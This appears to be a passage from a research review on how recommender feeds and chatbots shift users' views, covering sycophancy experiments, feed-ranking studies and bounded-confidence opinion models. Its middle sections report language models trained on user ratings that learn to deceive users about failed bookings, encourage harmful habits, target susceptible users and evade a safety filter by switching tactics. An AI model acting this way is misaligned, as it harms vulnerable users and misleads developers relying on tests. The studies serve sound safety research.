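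### Do click-maximising feeds make people predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this worry in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a feed trained to maximise clicks will change users' preferences to make users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views click more predictably.

The argument holds only if the feed can change users' tastes, users with extreme views click more reliably on what it can offer them, and training credits a recommendation with clicks that come much later. A user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but never clicks, so predictability alone isn't enough. Making users more predictable directly increases reward only if the reward is prediction accuracy, as in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender.

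The gain must also be large enough for training to detect. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the forum user zdgroff (2021) doubted that it was, because noise and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like would probably hide it. The break-even rates in the table don't account for this problem, so they hold only if training can detect even a tiny average gain.

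A reply to the post offered a simpler explanation, that people click on extreme content, so the feed shows them more of it, which makes them more extreme as a side effect. Both explanations predict the same feeds and the same users, so evidence that feeds radicalise people would not by itself support Russell's. The commenter suggested asking whether training would pick a different feed if extreme content did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would pick the same one. This question is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test.

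The evidence in that discussion was thin. Facebook had used reinforcement learning that could plan ahead to decide when to send notifications, but it was unclear whether the planning mattered. Other replies gave anecdotes about news channels changing people. No one cited a measurement showing that a feed had made its users more predictable. Russell's mechanism is plausible for a learner whose objective includes clicks far in the future, but that is weak evidence that it explains the politics of the 2010s.

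### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up clicks

An assistant can influence people more flexibly than a recommender because it writes its own material. The main experiment is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the cycle.

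| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

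Harmful behaviour became much more common in all four settings within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The advice setting comes closest to the two-step example, because the model's first reply affected what the user did, which in turn affected the rating of the next reply. In the other settings, the model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, so Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training can lead models to win approval at users' expense, but much weaker evidence that it can lead them to change users over months.

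### Targeting a susceptible minority

Most people seeking help with a harmful habit would not reward an assistant for encouraging it. So in another version of the therapy setting, the team made only some users susceptible and put hints about each user's character in a stored profile. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while treating everyone else much as before.

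The model learned to identify susceptible users even faster when the only hint was a preference for red over blue, which is unrelated to gullibility. In another test, half the users were susceptible and both groups' opening messages came from the same set, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were which. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Removing profiles would therefore make targeting less accurate without preventing the harmful behaviour, and users who never rewarded that behaviour would be subjected to it by mistake.

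An average over all users can easily miss harm of this kind. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Nothing in those tests identified the simulated user as susceptible.

### Why the safeguards only partly worked

The team first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they reduced the harm only a little. In the therapy setting, the examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests while the harmful behaviour continued, so a developer relying on those tests would have mistakenly thought the model was becoming safer.

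Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead raised doubts about whether the user really wanted to go. The filter had trouble recognising this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because removing one behaviour leaves the incentive in place and another behaviour takes over.

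The problem was different in the therapy and political settings, where the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline examples that remained. If users consistently give higher ratings to the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, training can lead the model to produce answers worse than any in its data.

The team also asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. In it, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, a developer who searched it only for stated plans to manipulate would have missed most of these cases.

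### How far simulated users exaggerate the risk

Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. They concede that some of the settings are unrealistic, particularly the booking tool that always fails and the risky choices that always turn out to be enjoyable. The 2% result makes the conclusion depend less on realism, because the conclusion then requires only that some users reward the behaviour and that the model can recognise them.

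El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, compared simulated approval with real people's preferences. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. In the simulation, one trained Llama model's sales pitches beat the original model's about 56% of the time. Human participants preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%. For sales pitches, at least, the simulated audience predicted average human preferences well.

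The harm was smaller than the paper's headline percentages suggest. The largest increase, 189%, was in the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained false claims, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. For Llama, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in the sales pitches that people preferred rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of their lead must have come from something other than deception. Harmful content still increased in nine of the ten comparisons across both models.

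Another part of the objection is that Williams and colleagues rewarded only users' approval, whereas developers also reward accuracy and safety. Real clicks are also much rarer and noisier than a rating for every reply. Both differences should slow the learning of harmful behaviour, though how well the other rewards protect users depends on their weight. Better training methods would also let a model learn over long conversations, which was not possible in the experiment.

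*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a 2026 evaluation of frontier models, gives some reason for calm about current systems. It found that rates of manipulation varied widely between scenarios, and that the most extreme rates required prompts that explicitly permitted manipulation. The researchers don't expect substantial near-term harm from the behaviours they recorded. The models' ranking also changed from task to task, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. Tests of existing models can't establish how further training on user feedback would change them.

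### What deployed systems show

The clearest case from a deployed assistant is the GPT-4o update that made the model's answers more agreeable. But agreeable answers please people immediately, so a model trained to maximize only immediate reward would produce them too. OpenAI did not report whether users' preferences changed, or whether such changes affected later rewards.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. The pattern is a reason to investigate those platforms, but with so few cases and no comparison group, it can't establish that training on user feedback caused the harm.

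OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people enjoy today and regret next month. But in the two-step example, rewarding long-term satisfaction makes the nudge worthwhile, because the woman is more satisfied afterwards. A longer horizon protects her only if the developer can also tell whether she is happier because the answers improved or because the assistant changed what she wants.

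## Whether assistants and ranked feeds move people's views

Assistants can change people's opinions within minutes, though often only slightly. The assistants people like best are not the ones that change their opinions most. Ranked feeds are harder to study because people have usually used them for years before an experiment begins.

### Assistants that argue for a position

Some of the first evidence came from writing tools. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that favoured one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey straight afterwards.

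Conversations with chatbots can also move people's views. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss policy questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. After an average of about five exchanges, people had moved towards the chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their party's. The topics were obscure, such as a wildlife-trade law from 1900, so few participants can have held firm views beforehand.

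People's views changed much less on everyday controversies. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. In two groups, GPT-4o argued against the person's initial view for at least ten minutes. One group used a standard version and the other a personalised version, which was given the person's demographic details, self-description and opinions. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. Neither chatbot's effect differed significantly from the control group's.

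The chatbots' ratings changed more than the people's. The researchers asked for the model's own rating after each conversation, and it had moved by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between person and chatbot halved, from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot's rating moved. These shifts happened without retraining, and people noticed only part of them.

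The control group also read an opposing argument, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to reading one. It doesn't show that people are hard to move. The averages ignore direction, so someone who hardened their view counts the same as someone who softened it. The margin of error is wide enough that the standard chatbot could have added almost half a point.

### People rate agreement highly

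*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested whether people prefer an assistant that shares their views. A representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as higher taxes on the rich. The assistant was randomly assigned to argue for or against. People rated the assistant as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion.

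In one study, people's opinions changed more when an assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed. On average, people moved about 0.2 points towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Part of the difference may be a statistical artefact. Someone who gives an unusually strong answer the first time tends to give a milder one the second time, which looks like persuasion if the assistant disagreed and like resistance if it agreed. The study had no control group without a conversation to correct for this. Still, how persuasive people found an assistant was a poor guide to how much it had changed their opinions.

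Training on such ratings would therefore reward agreement, even though disagreement changes more minds. This could still do harm, because agreement can make people surer of the position they already hold or move them further in the same direction.

### What a sycophantic assistant does to its users

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test whether chatbots change political views. In the first, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a second with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to challenge them. A control group talked about cats and dogs.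 Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the ordinary models had no effect on attitudes.

The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. Removing the validation but keeping the one-sided facts would therefore mostly make the assistant less pleasant. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they have little reason to correct for a slant they agree with.

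An assistant's agreement also affects how people judge their own behaviour. In the main experiment of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement then rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who received disapproval, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the assistant more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

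In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in someone else's conflict. The effects on their judgments were larger. People trusted the AI less, but the reply affected them about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human, so labelling advice as AI-written seems unlikely to protect people from its influence.

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving assistant making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral assistant. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people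 blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral assistant did.

The same team ran one of the few experiments that lasted longer than a day. It assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, and asked those with an assistant to discuss personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic assistant did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session.

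People's feelings about the assistant and their social lives did change. Compared with the neutral group, those with the sycophantic assistant had a weaker preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than from the assistant, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with others. This could matter for drift even if no opinion has moved yet, because friends and family are often the ones who tell people they are wrong.

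### Ordinary advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann found that even sycophantic advice can reduce disagreement. They asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and which public policies to support. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

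The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, chatting with it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not make it significantly wider than it was without a chat. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

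The likely explanation is that the assistant told people things they hadn't considered. Accuracy on decisions with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations, and opposing groups came closer together when the assistant raised more arguments against their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from an assistant and allow for it, so only unusual amounts of sycophancy mislead them. Opinions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, which supports this suggestion.

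The demand for agreement also has a limit. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried three assistants and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, though the alternatives were neutral and challenging. People may like some agreement and tire of too much, which would explain both results.

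The results of the political and economic experiments are more alike than their headlines suggest. In both, the ordinary assistant did not make people more extreme on average, but adding sycophancy left them more extreme than the ordinary model did. The experiments differ on whether strong sycophancy leaves people further apart than no conversation at all. New information may explain this difference, since most people have heard the main arguments about gun control but not those about an unfamiliar investment problem.

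### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that careful reasoning is not enough to protect a user from being misled by a flattering chatbot. The user in their model is an ideal Bayesian, who changes her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps.

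1. The user states an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety, whereas the chance would be 2/5 if vaccines were dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability $1-\pi$ it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability $\pi$, the *sycophancy rate*, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
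4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

Suppose she assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each report in favour of safety multiplies her odds that vaccines are safe by $\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$, and each report against divides them by 1.5. Twelve more reports on one side than the other are enough to make her 99% sure.

The loop is easiest to see when $\pi = 1$, where the chatbot always agrees with what the user has just said and isn't designed to promote either view. Her first statement is equally likely to go either way. If she voices a worry about vaccines, the chatbot supports it, and she now thinks it 60% likely that they are dangerous. That makes her more likely to voice the worry again, and after five supportive replies in a row she is 88% sure. In the simulations, half of such users became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous within 100 rounds.

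Less sycophancy can be enough. Consider a user who is already almost sure that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot gives her a supporting fact 40% of the time, so the evidence gradually pulls her back. With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance of support in each round is

$$0.4\,(1-\pi) + \pi = 0.4 + 0.6\,\pi.$$

Once $\pi$ exceeds about 0.17, more than half the replies support her, and the conversation pushes her further into error on average.

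Making the chatbot truthful raises this threshold but does not remove it. A truthful sycophant can support her view only if at least one of the two facts does, which has probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. The chance of support is then $0.4 + 0.24\,\pi$, which passes one half at a $\pi$ of about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50–70% for the leading models of 2025, but it comes from a different kind of test and is only a rough guide. Below the thresholds, users can still become sure of the wrong answer by chance. In the simulations, this happened significantly more often at $\pi = 0.1$ than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot never lied.

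The researchers then told the user about sycophancy. She no longer assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and in each round she estimates both whether vaccines are safe and how sycophantic the chatbot is. This makes false certainty much less common, but it remains more common than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ is between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher rates, she soon notices that the chatbot echoes her and stops learning from it. A sycophantic chatbot that states only true facts is harder to detect, because selected facts look much like a fair sample, so it causes more false certainty among informed users than one that invents its evidence.

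If the informed user is right about how the chatbot works, Bayesian updating ensures that at most one in 99 such users can ever become 99% sure of the wrong answer, averaged over the sycophancy rates the user considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to a user who wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Real people probably fall between the two. The simulations show that a spiral can happen without faulty reasoning, but they don't measure how common spirals are, because real people, unlike the users in the model, can also ask a doctor or read a newspaper.

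### Becoming surer without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result. A person has some initial evidence $d_0$ and tells the chatbot her favourite hypothesis. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ of what she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true. She treats the example as independent evidence and updates her belief in each hypothesis $h$. Averaged over everyone who does this,

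$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The average belief in each hypothesis doesn't change, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But a person who keeps receiving examples that fit her hypothesis becomes increasingly sure of it. A population split evenly between two hypotheses can end up as two camps, each certain of its own, even though everyone has talked only to a chatbot. A survey that reported only the average opinion would show no drift.

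An experiment tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something too narrow, such as "increases by two". GPT-5.1 showed each participant further sequences, and in each of three rounds the participant stated a guess and their confidence in it.

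| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a scale of 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Followed its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In both groups, more than 90% of people failed to find the rule, and on average people became more confident. The effect on confidence is better established than the effect on finding the rule, because the difference in how often people found it with confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better alone.

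The default chatbot did harm in this puzzle but helped in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, probably because it contributed different things. In the puzzle, it gave only examples chosen to match the person's guess. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decisions, it also gave facts and counterarguments the person hadn't thought of. If training on user feedback gradually removes these because people rate them poorly, an assistant could shift from helping, as it did with the decisions, towards doing harm, as it did in the puzzle.

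### Assistants that make people more moderate or more accurate

Developers can also use an assistant's influence to make people's views less extreme. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans talk with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. In the treatment group, the chatbot used fact-checked arguments to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale. It reduced what Walter calls polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and the effect was still statistically significant a month later. The follow-up looked like an unrelated survey, so people had little reason to give the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

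Walter measured distance from the midpoint, so strictly speaking, the drop was in extremity. The comparison also favors the treatment, because Walter instructed the control chatbot to validate people and strengthen their confidence in their views, which may have made that group more extreme.

A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with a written list of the same arguments and with people who earned a bonus for persuading someone. All three reduced extremity by about 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. The experiment had no untreated group and excluded people who began at the midpoint, so some of the movement towards the middle may be people giving slightly different answers the second time. People enjoyed the AI conversation most, but learning something new and trusting the source predicted who changed their mind, and enjoyment did not.

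The best-known evidence of a lasting effect concerns false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average compared with a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, and the effect had not faded two months later.

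This is also induced drift, but the developers gave these chatbots a goal other than user approval. The results show how a conversation can change someone's views, but not how training on thumbs-up clicks would lead an assistant to influence them.

### Experiments on ranked feeds

A recommender influences people through what it selects, so researchers test its influence by changing the selection. Academics and Meta together ran the largest experiments of this kind, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, they replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content,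 but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

Nyhan and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) kept the feed's ranking but showed roughly 23,000 users less from sources that shared their politics. Exposure to those sources fell by about a third over three months, with no measurable effect on ideological extremity, hostility towards the other party or belief in false claims.

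These results are strong evidence that a few months of ranking does not have a large effect on the average user. They are less informative about ranking in normal times, because the ranked feed in the comparison was not the usual one. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election in ways that reduced untrustworthy news.

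Later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign, without the platform's cooperation. For ten days, some saw fewer posts expressing hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and others saw more. Seeing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. These feelings can change without any change in people's opinions on policy.

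In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their hostility towards the other side.

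The users' behaviour helps explain the difference. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off, so their chronological feed still contained those accounts. This suggests that the Facebook experiment tested whether a ranked feed's effects reverse within three months, rather than whether it ever had any, since most of those users had already spent years with one.

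### Why weeks say little about years

Suppose a feed moves its users' views by 0.02 standard deviations every three months, a shift small enough for even a large experiment to miss. If none of this shift fades, it adds up to 0.8 standard deviations over ten years, which would be a major change in public opinion. If a fraction $\delta$ of the accumulated shift fades each quarter, the total cannot exceed $0.02/\delta$. That limit is 0.2 if a tenth fades each quarter, and a negligible 0.04 if half does.

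A three-month experiment with no detectable effect is compatible with all of these outcomes, because it does not measure how quickly a small shift fades. It is also not evidence of a large long-run effect. The follow-ups to the chatbot experiments suggest that some changes fade slowly, but those experiments tested deliberate persuasion with strong arguments, and the effects of a feed's weaker influence may not last as long.

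The yearly push from assistants may also grow. Social-computing researcher Dana Calacci told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model. Ibrahim and colleagues found no growth in certainty over three weeks, but their assistants had no memory of earlier conversations, so the experiment could not show whether sycophancy builds up from one conversation to the next.

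Experiments on individuals also miss effects that work through other people. When researchers change one person's feed, her friends still use the old one, and politicians and publishers still write for it. If ranking has made political conversation angrier overall, people in both the treatment and control groups will encounter that anger, so comparing the groups won't measure this shared effect.

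### When the system is learning too

Assistants can make people's opinions more or less extreme, sometimes for months. But almost no study follows people while the system is also learning from them. Most experiments with assistants fixed the assistant's behaviour in advance. Jiang and colleagues measured change in both the person and the assistant, but only within one conversation, after which the model was the same as before. Qiu and colleagues looked for signs that people and the system influence each other over time, but they used logs of real conversations, in which users had not been randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant.

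The X experiment comes closest to studying feedback between users and a ranking system, because the platform's ranking responds to what people do and the new accounts users followed changed what they saw later. But the researchers measured how the feed affected people, but not how their reactions changed the ranking for the next user.

An experiment on the whole loop would need at least two copies of an assistant, one frozen and one that learns from its own users' feedback through several updates. Researchers would assign users to the copies at random and survey them privately. Comparing drift among the frozen copy's users with drift among people who had no assistant would show the assistant's direct influence. Any further difference between the two copies' users would show the effect of learning from feedback. With pooled feedback, everyone using a copy shares the same learner, so a single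 pair of copies might differ by chance. The researchers would need many pairs, each with its own users, and enough time for those users to influence the next version.

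## Bounded-confidence models: when opinions merge and when they split

No experiment has covered the whole feedback loop, so researchers rely on mathematical models. The simplest ones include only people who influence one another. They show how a population's opinions can change without an assistant, and later models add one to the same equations.

In the classic averaging model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's:

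$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j(t).$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ listens to person $j$. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change, and a weight of 0 means that $i$ ignores $j$.

If everyone keeps some weight on their own opinion and the network is connected, meaning that a chain of influence leads from each person to every other, then all opinions converge on one value, however far apart they started. After enough rounds, say $k$, the first person's original opinion has influenced everyone's. If it makes up a share $c$ of each new opinion, the rest is an average of numbers between the old lowest and highest values. The new opinions therefore fit into an interval $(1-c)$ times as long as the old one. With $c = 0.1$, the range shrinks by at least 10% every $k$ rounds, so it approaches zero.

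Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, show that disagreement can survive if people's attention to each other fades fast enough. In their example, one man never changes his mind, and a woman gives his opinion a weight of $1/t$ in round $t$, starting with round 2. She still ends up agreeing with him completely, even though the weight shrinks to zero. If the weight is $1/t^2$, she moves only halfway to his opinion. Most averaging models don't let attention fade in this way, and they predict agreement in almost every case. In 1964 Robert Abelson, an early modeller of attitudes, asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a community split into two camps.

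### Ignoring people who are too far away

Bounded-confidence models address Abelson's question by making influence depend on how far apart two people's opinions are. The confidence bound ε is the largest difference of opinion at which one person still influences another. *Cross-Issue Solidarity and Truth Convergence in Opinion Dynamics* (Tan and Cheong, 2017) traces the idea to social judgement theory in psychology, which predicts that two people's opinions move closer only if each falls within the other's "latitude of acceptance".

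In the Hegselmann-Krause model, everyone updates at once. If $I_i(t)$ is the set of people whose opinions are within ε of person $i$'s, including $i$ herself, her next opinion is their plain average:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t).$$

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, two people meet at random at each step. If they differ by more than ε, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves part of the way towards the other:

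$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mu\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + \mu\,(x_i - x_j),$$

where both right-hand sides use the opinions from before the meeting. The number $\mu$ is at most ½, and at ½ both people adopt the midpoint. The first rule resembles a forum where everyone reads everyone, and the second a series of private conversations.

### Six people and two confidence bounds

Suppose six neighbours, A to F, hold opinions on rent caps of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With ε = 0.24, the Hegselmann-Krause rule gives:

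| Update | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.767 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.363 | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.687 |

At first, each person hears only the people next to her on the scale. A hears herself and B, so she moves to 0.1, while B averages 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and stays where she is. C and D do not move until the third update, when they come slightly closer together. By then A has risen to 0.192, which puts her within 0.24 of C for the first time. C now averages A, B, herself and D, and including A lowers her to 0.363. D moves up in the same way. The gap between C and D widens from 0.178 to 0.274, so they stop hearing each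 other, and after one more update there are two groups of three.

The split happened because C gained a contact. If the six had kept averaging only with their original contacts, they would all have converged to 0.5, by DeGroot's result. *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models* (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016) draws the same contrast between a fixed network, which reaches consensus, and one in which people drop contacts whose opinions are too different from their own.

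With ε = 0.45, everyone also hears the people two places away. The opinions become 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after the first update, and 0.375, 0.44, 0.5, 0.5, 0.56 and 0.625 after the second. All six are now within 0.45 of one another, so the third update takes everyone to 0.5.

Under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, the result depends on who meets whom. With ε = 0.24 and $\mu$ = ½, if A meets B, C meets D and E meets F, the six end as three pairs at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, too far apart to influence one another. If instead B meets C and D meets E, those four form pairs at 0.3 and 0.7, and A and F remain alone at the ends.

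### Why the groups form and stay apart

Three general facts about the Hegselmann-Krause model explain the table. Hegselmann and Krause state all three, and Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008) give short proofs in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity (Extended version)*.

Opinions keep their order when each person moves to the average of the opinions they can hear. If A is below B, the people only A can hear are below those both can hear, and the people only B can hear are above them, so A's average can't exceed B's. The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule doesn't always preserve order, because when two people move to their midpoint, one of them can pass a third person whose opinion lies between theirs.

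A gap wider than ε between two people next to each other on the scale never closes. Nobody below the gap hears anyone above it, so the highest person below it averages only opinions equal to or lower than her own and cannot rise. Likewise, the lowest person above it cannot fall. From then on, the two sides behave as separate populations.

The process also stops after finitely many updates. The lowest opinion never falls and can't rise past the highest, so it must approach some limit, perhaps together with several others. If the next person up stayed within ε of them but approached a different limit, she would keep pulling them higher. So either she joins them or a permanent gap wider than ε opens, and the same argument then applies to the people above the gap. Once everyone in a separated group is within ε of everyone else in it, they all move to the same average and stop. Final groups are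 therefore always more than ε apart.

### How many groups to expect

In a large population with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, Hegselmann and Krause saw change start at the ends and reach the centre only later. People near 0 hear mostly opinions above their own, so they move inwards and bunch together. Others within reach of the bunch move towards it, which thins out the opinions just beyond it until a gap opens.

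Neighbouring groups usually end much further apart than ε. Blondel and colleagues found a spacing of about 2.2ε in simulations of the Hegselmann-Krause model, though they could not prove it. For the Deffuant-Weisbuch model with $\mu$ = ½, Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, found almost the same spacing between large groups, about 2.16ε. As a rule of thumb, the number of large groups is therefore

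$$\text{groups} \approx \frac{1}{2.2\,\varepsilon}.$$

Single runs by Hegselmann and Krause show how rough this is.

| ε | Starting opinions | Groups in the simulation | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 625, random | 38 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 100, evenly spaced | 9 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 625, random | 2 | 3 |
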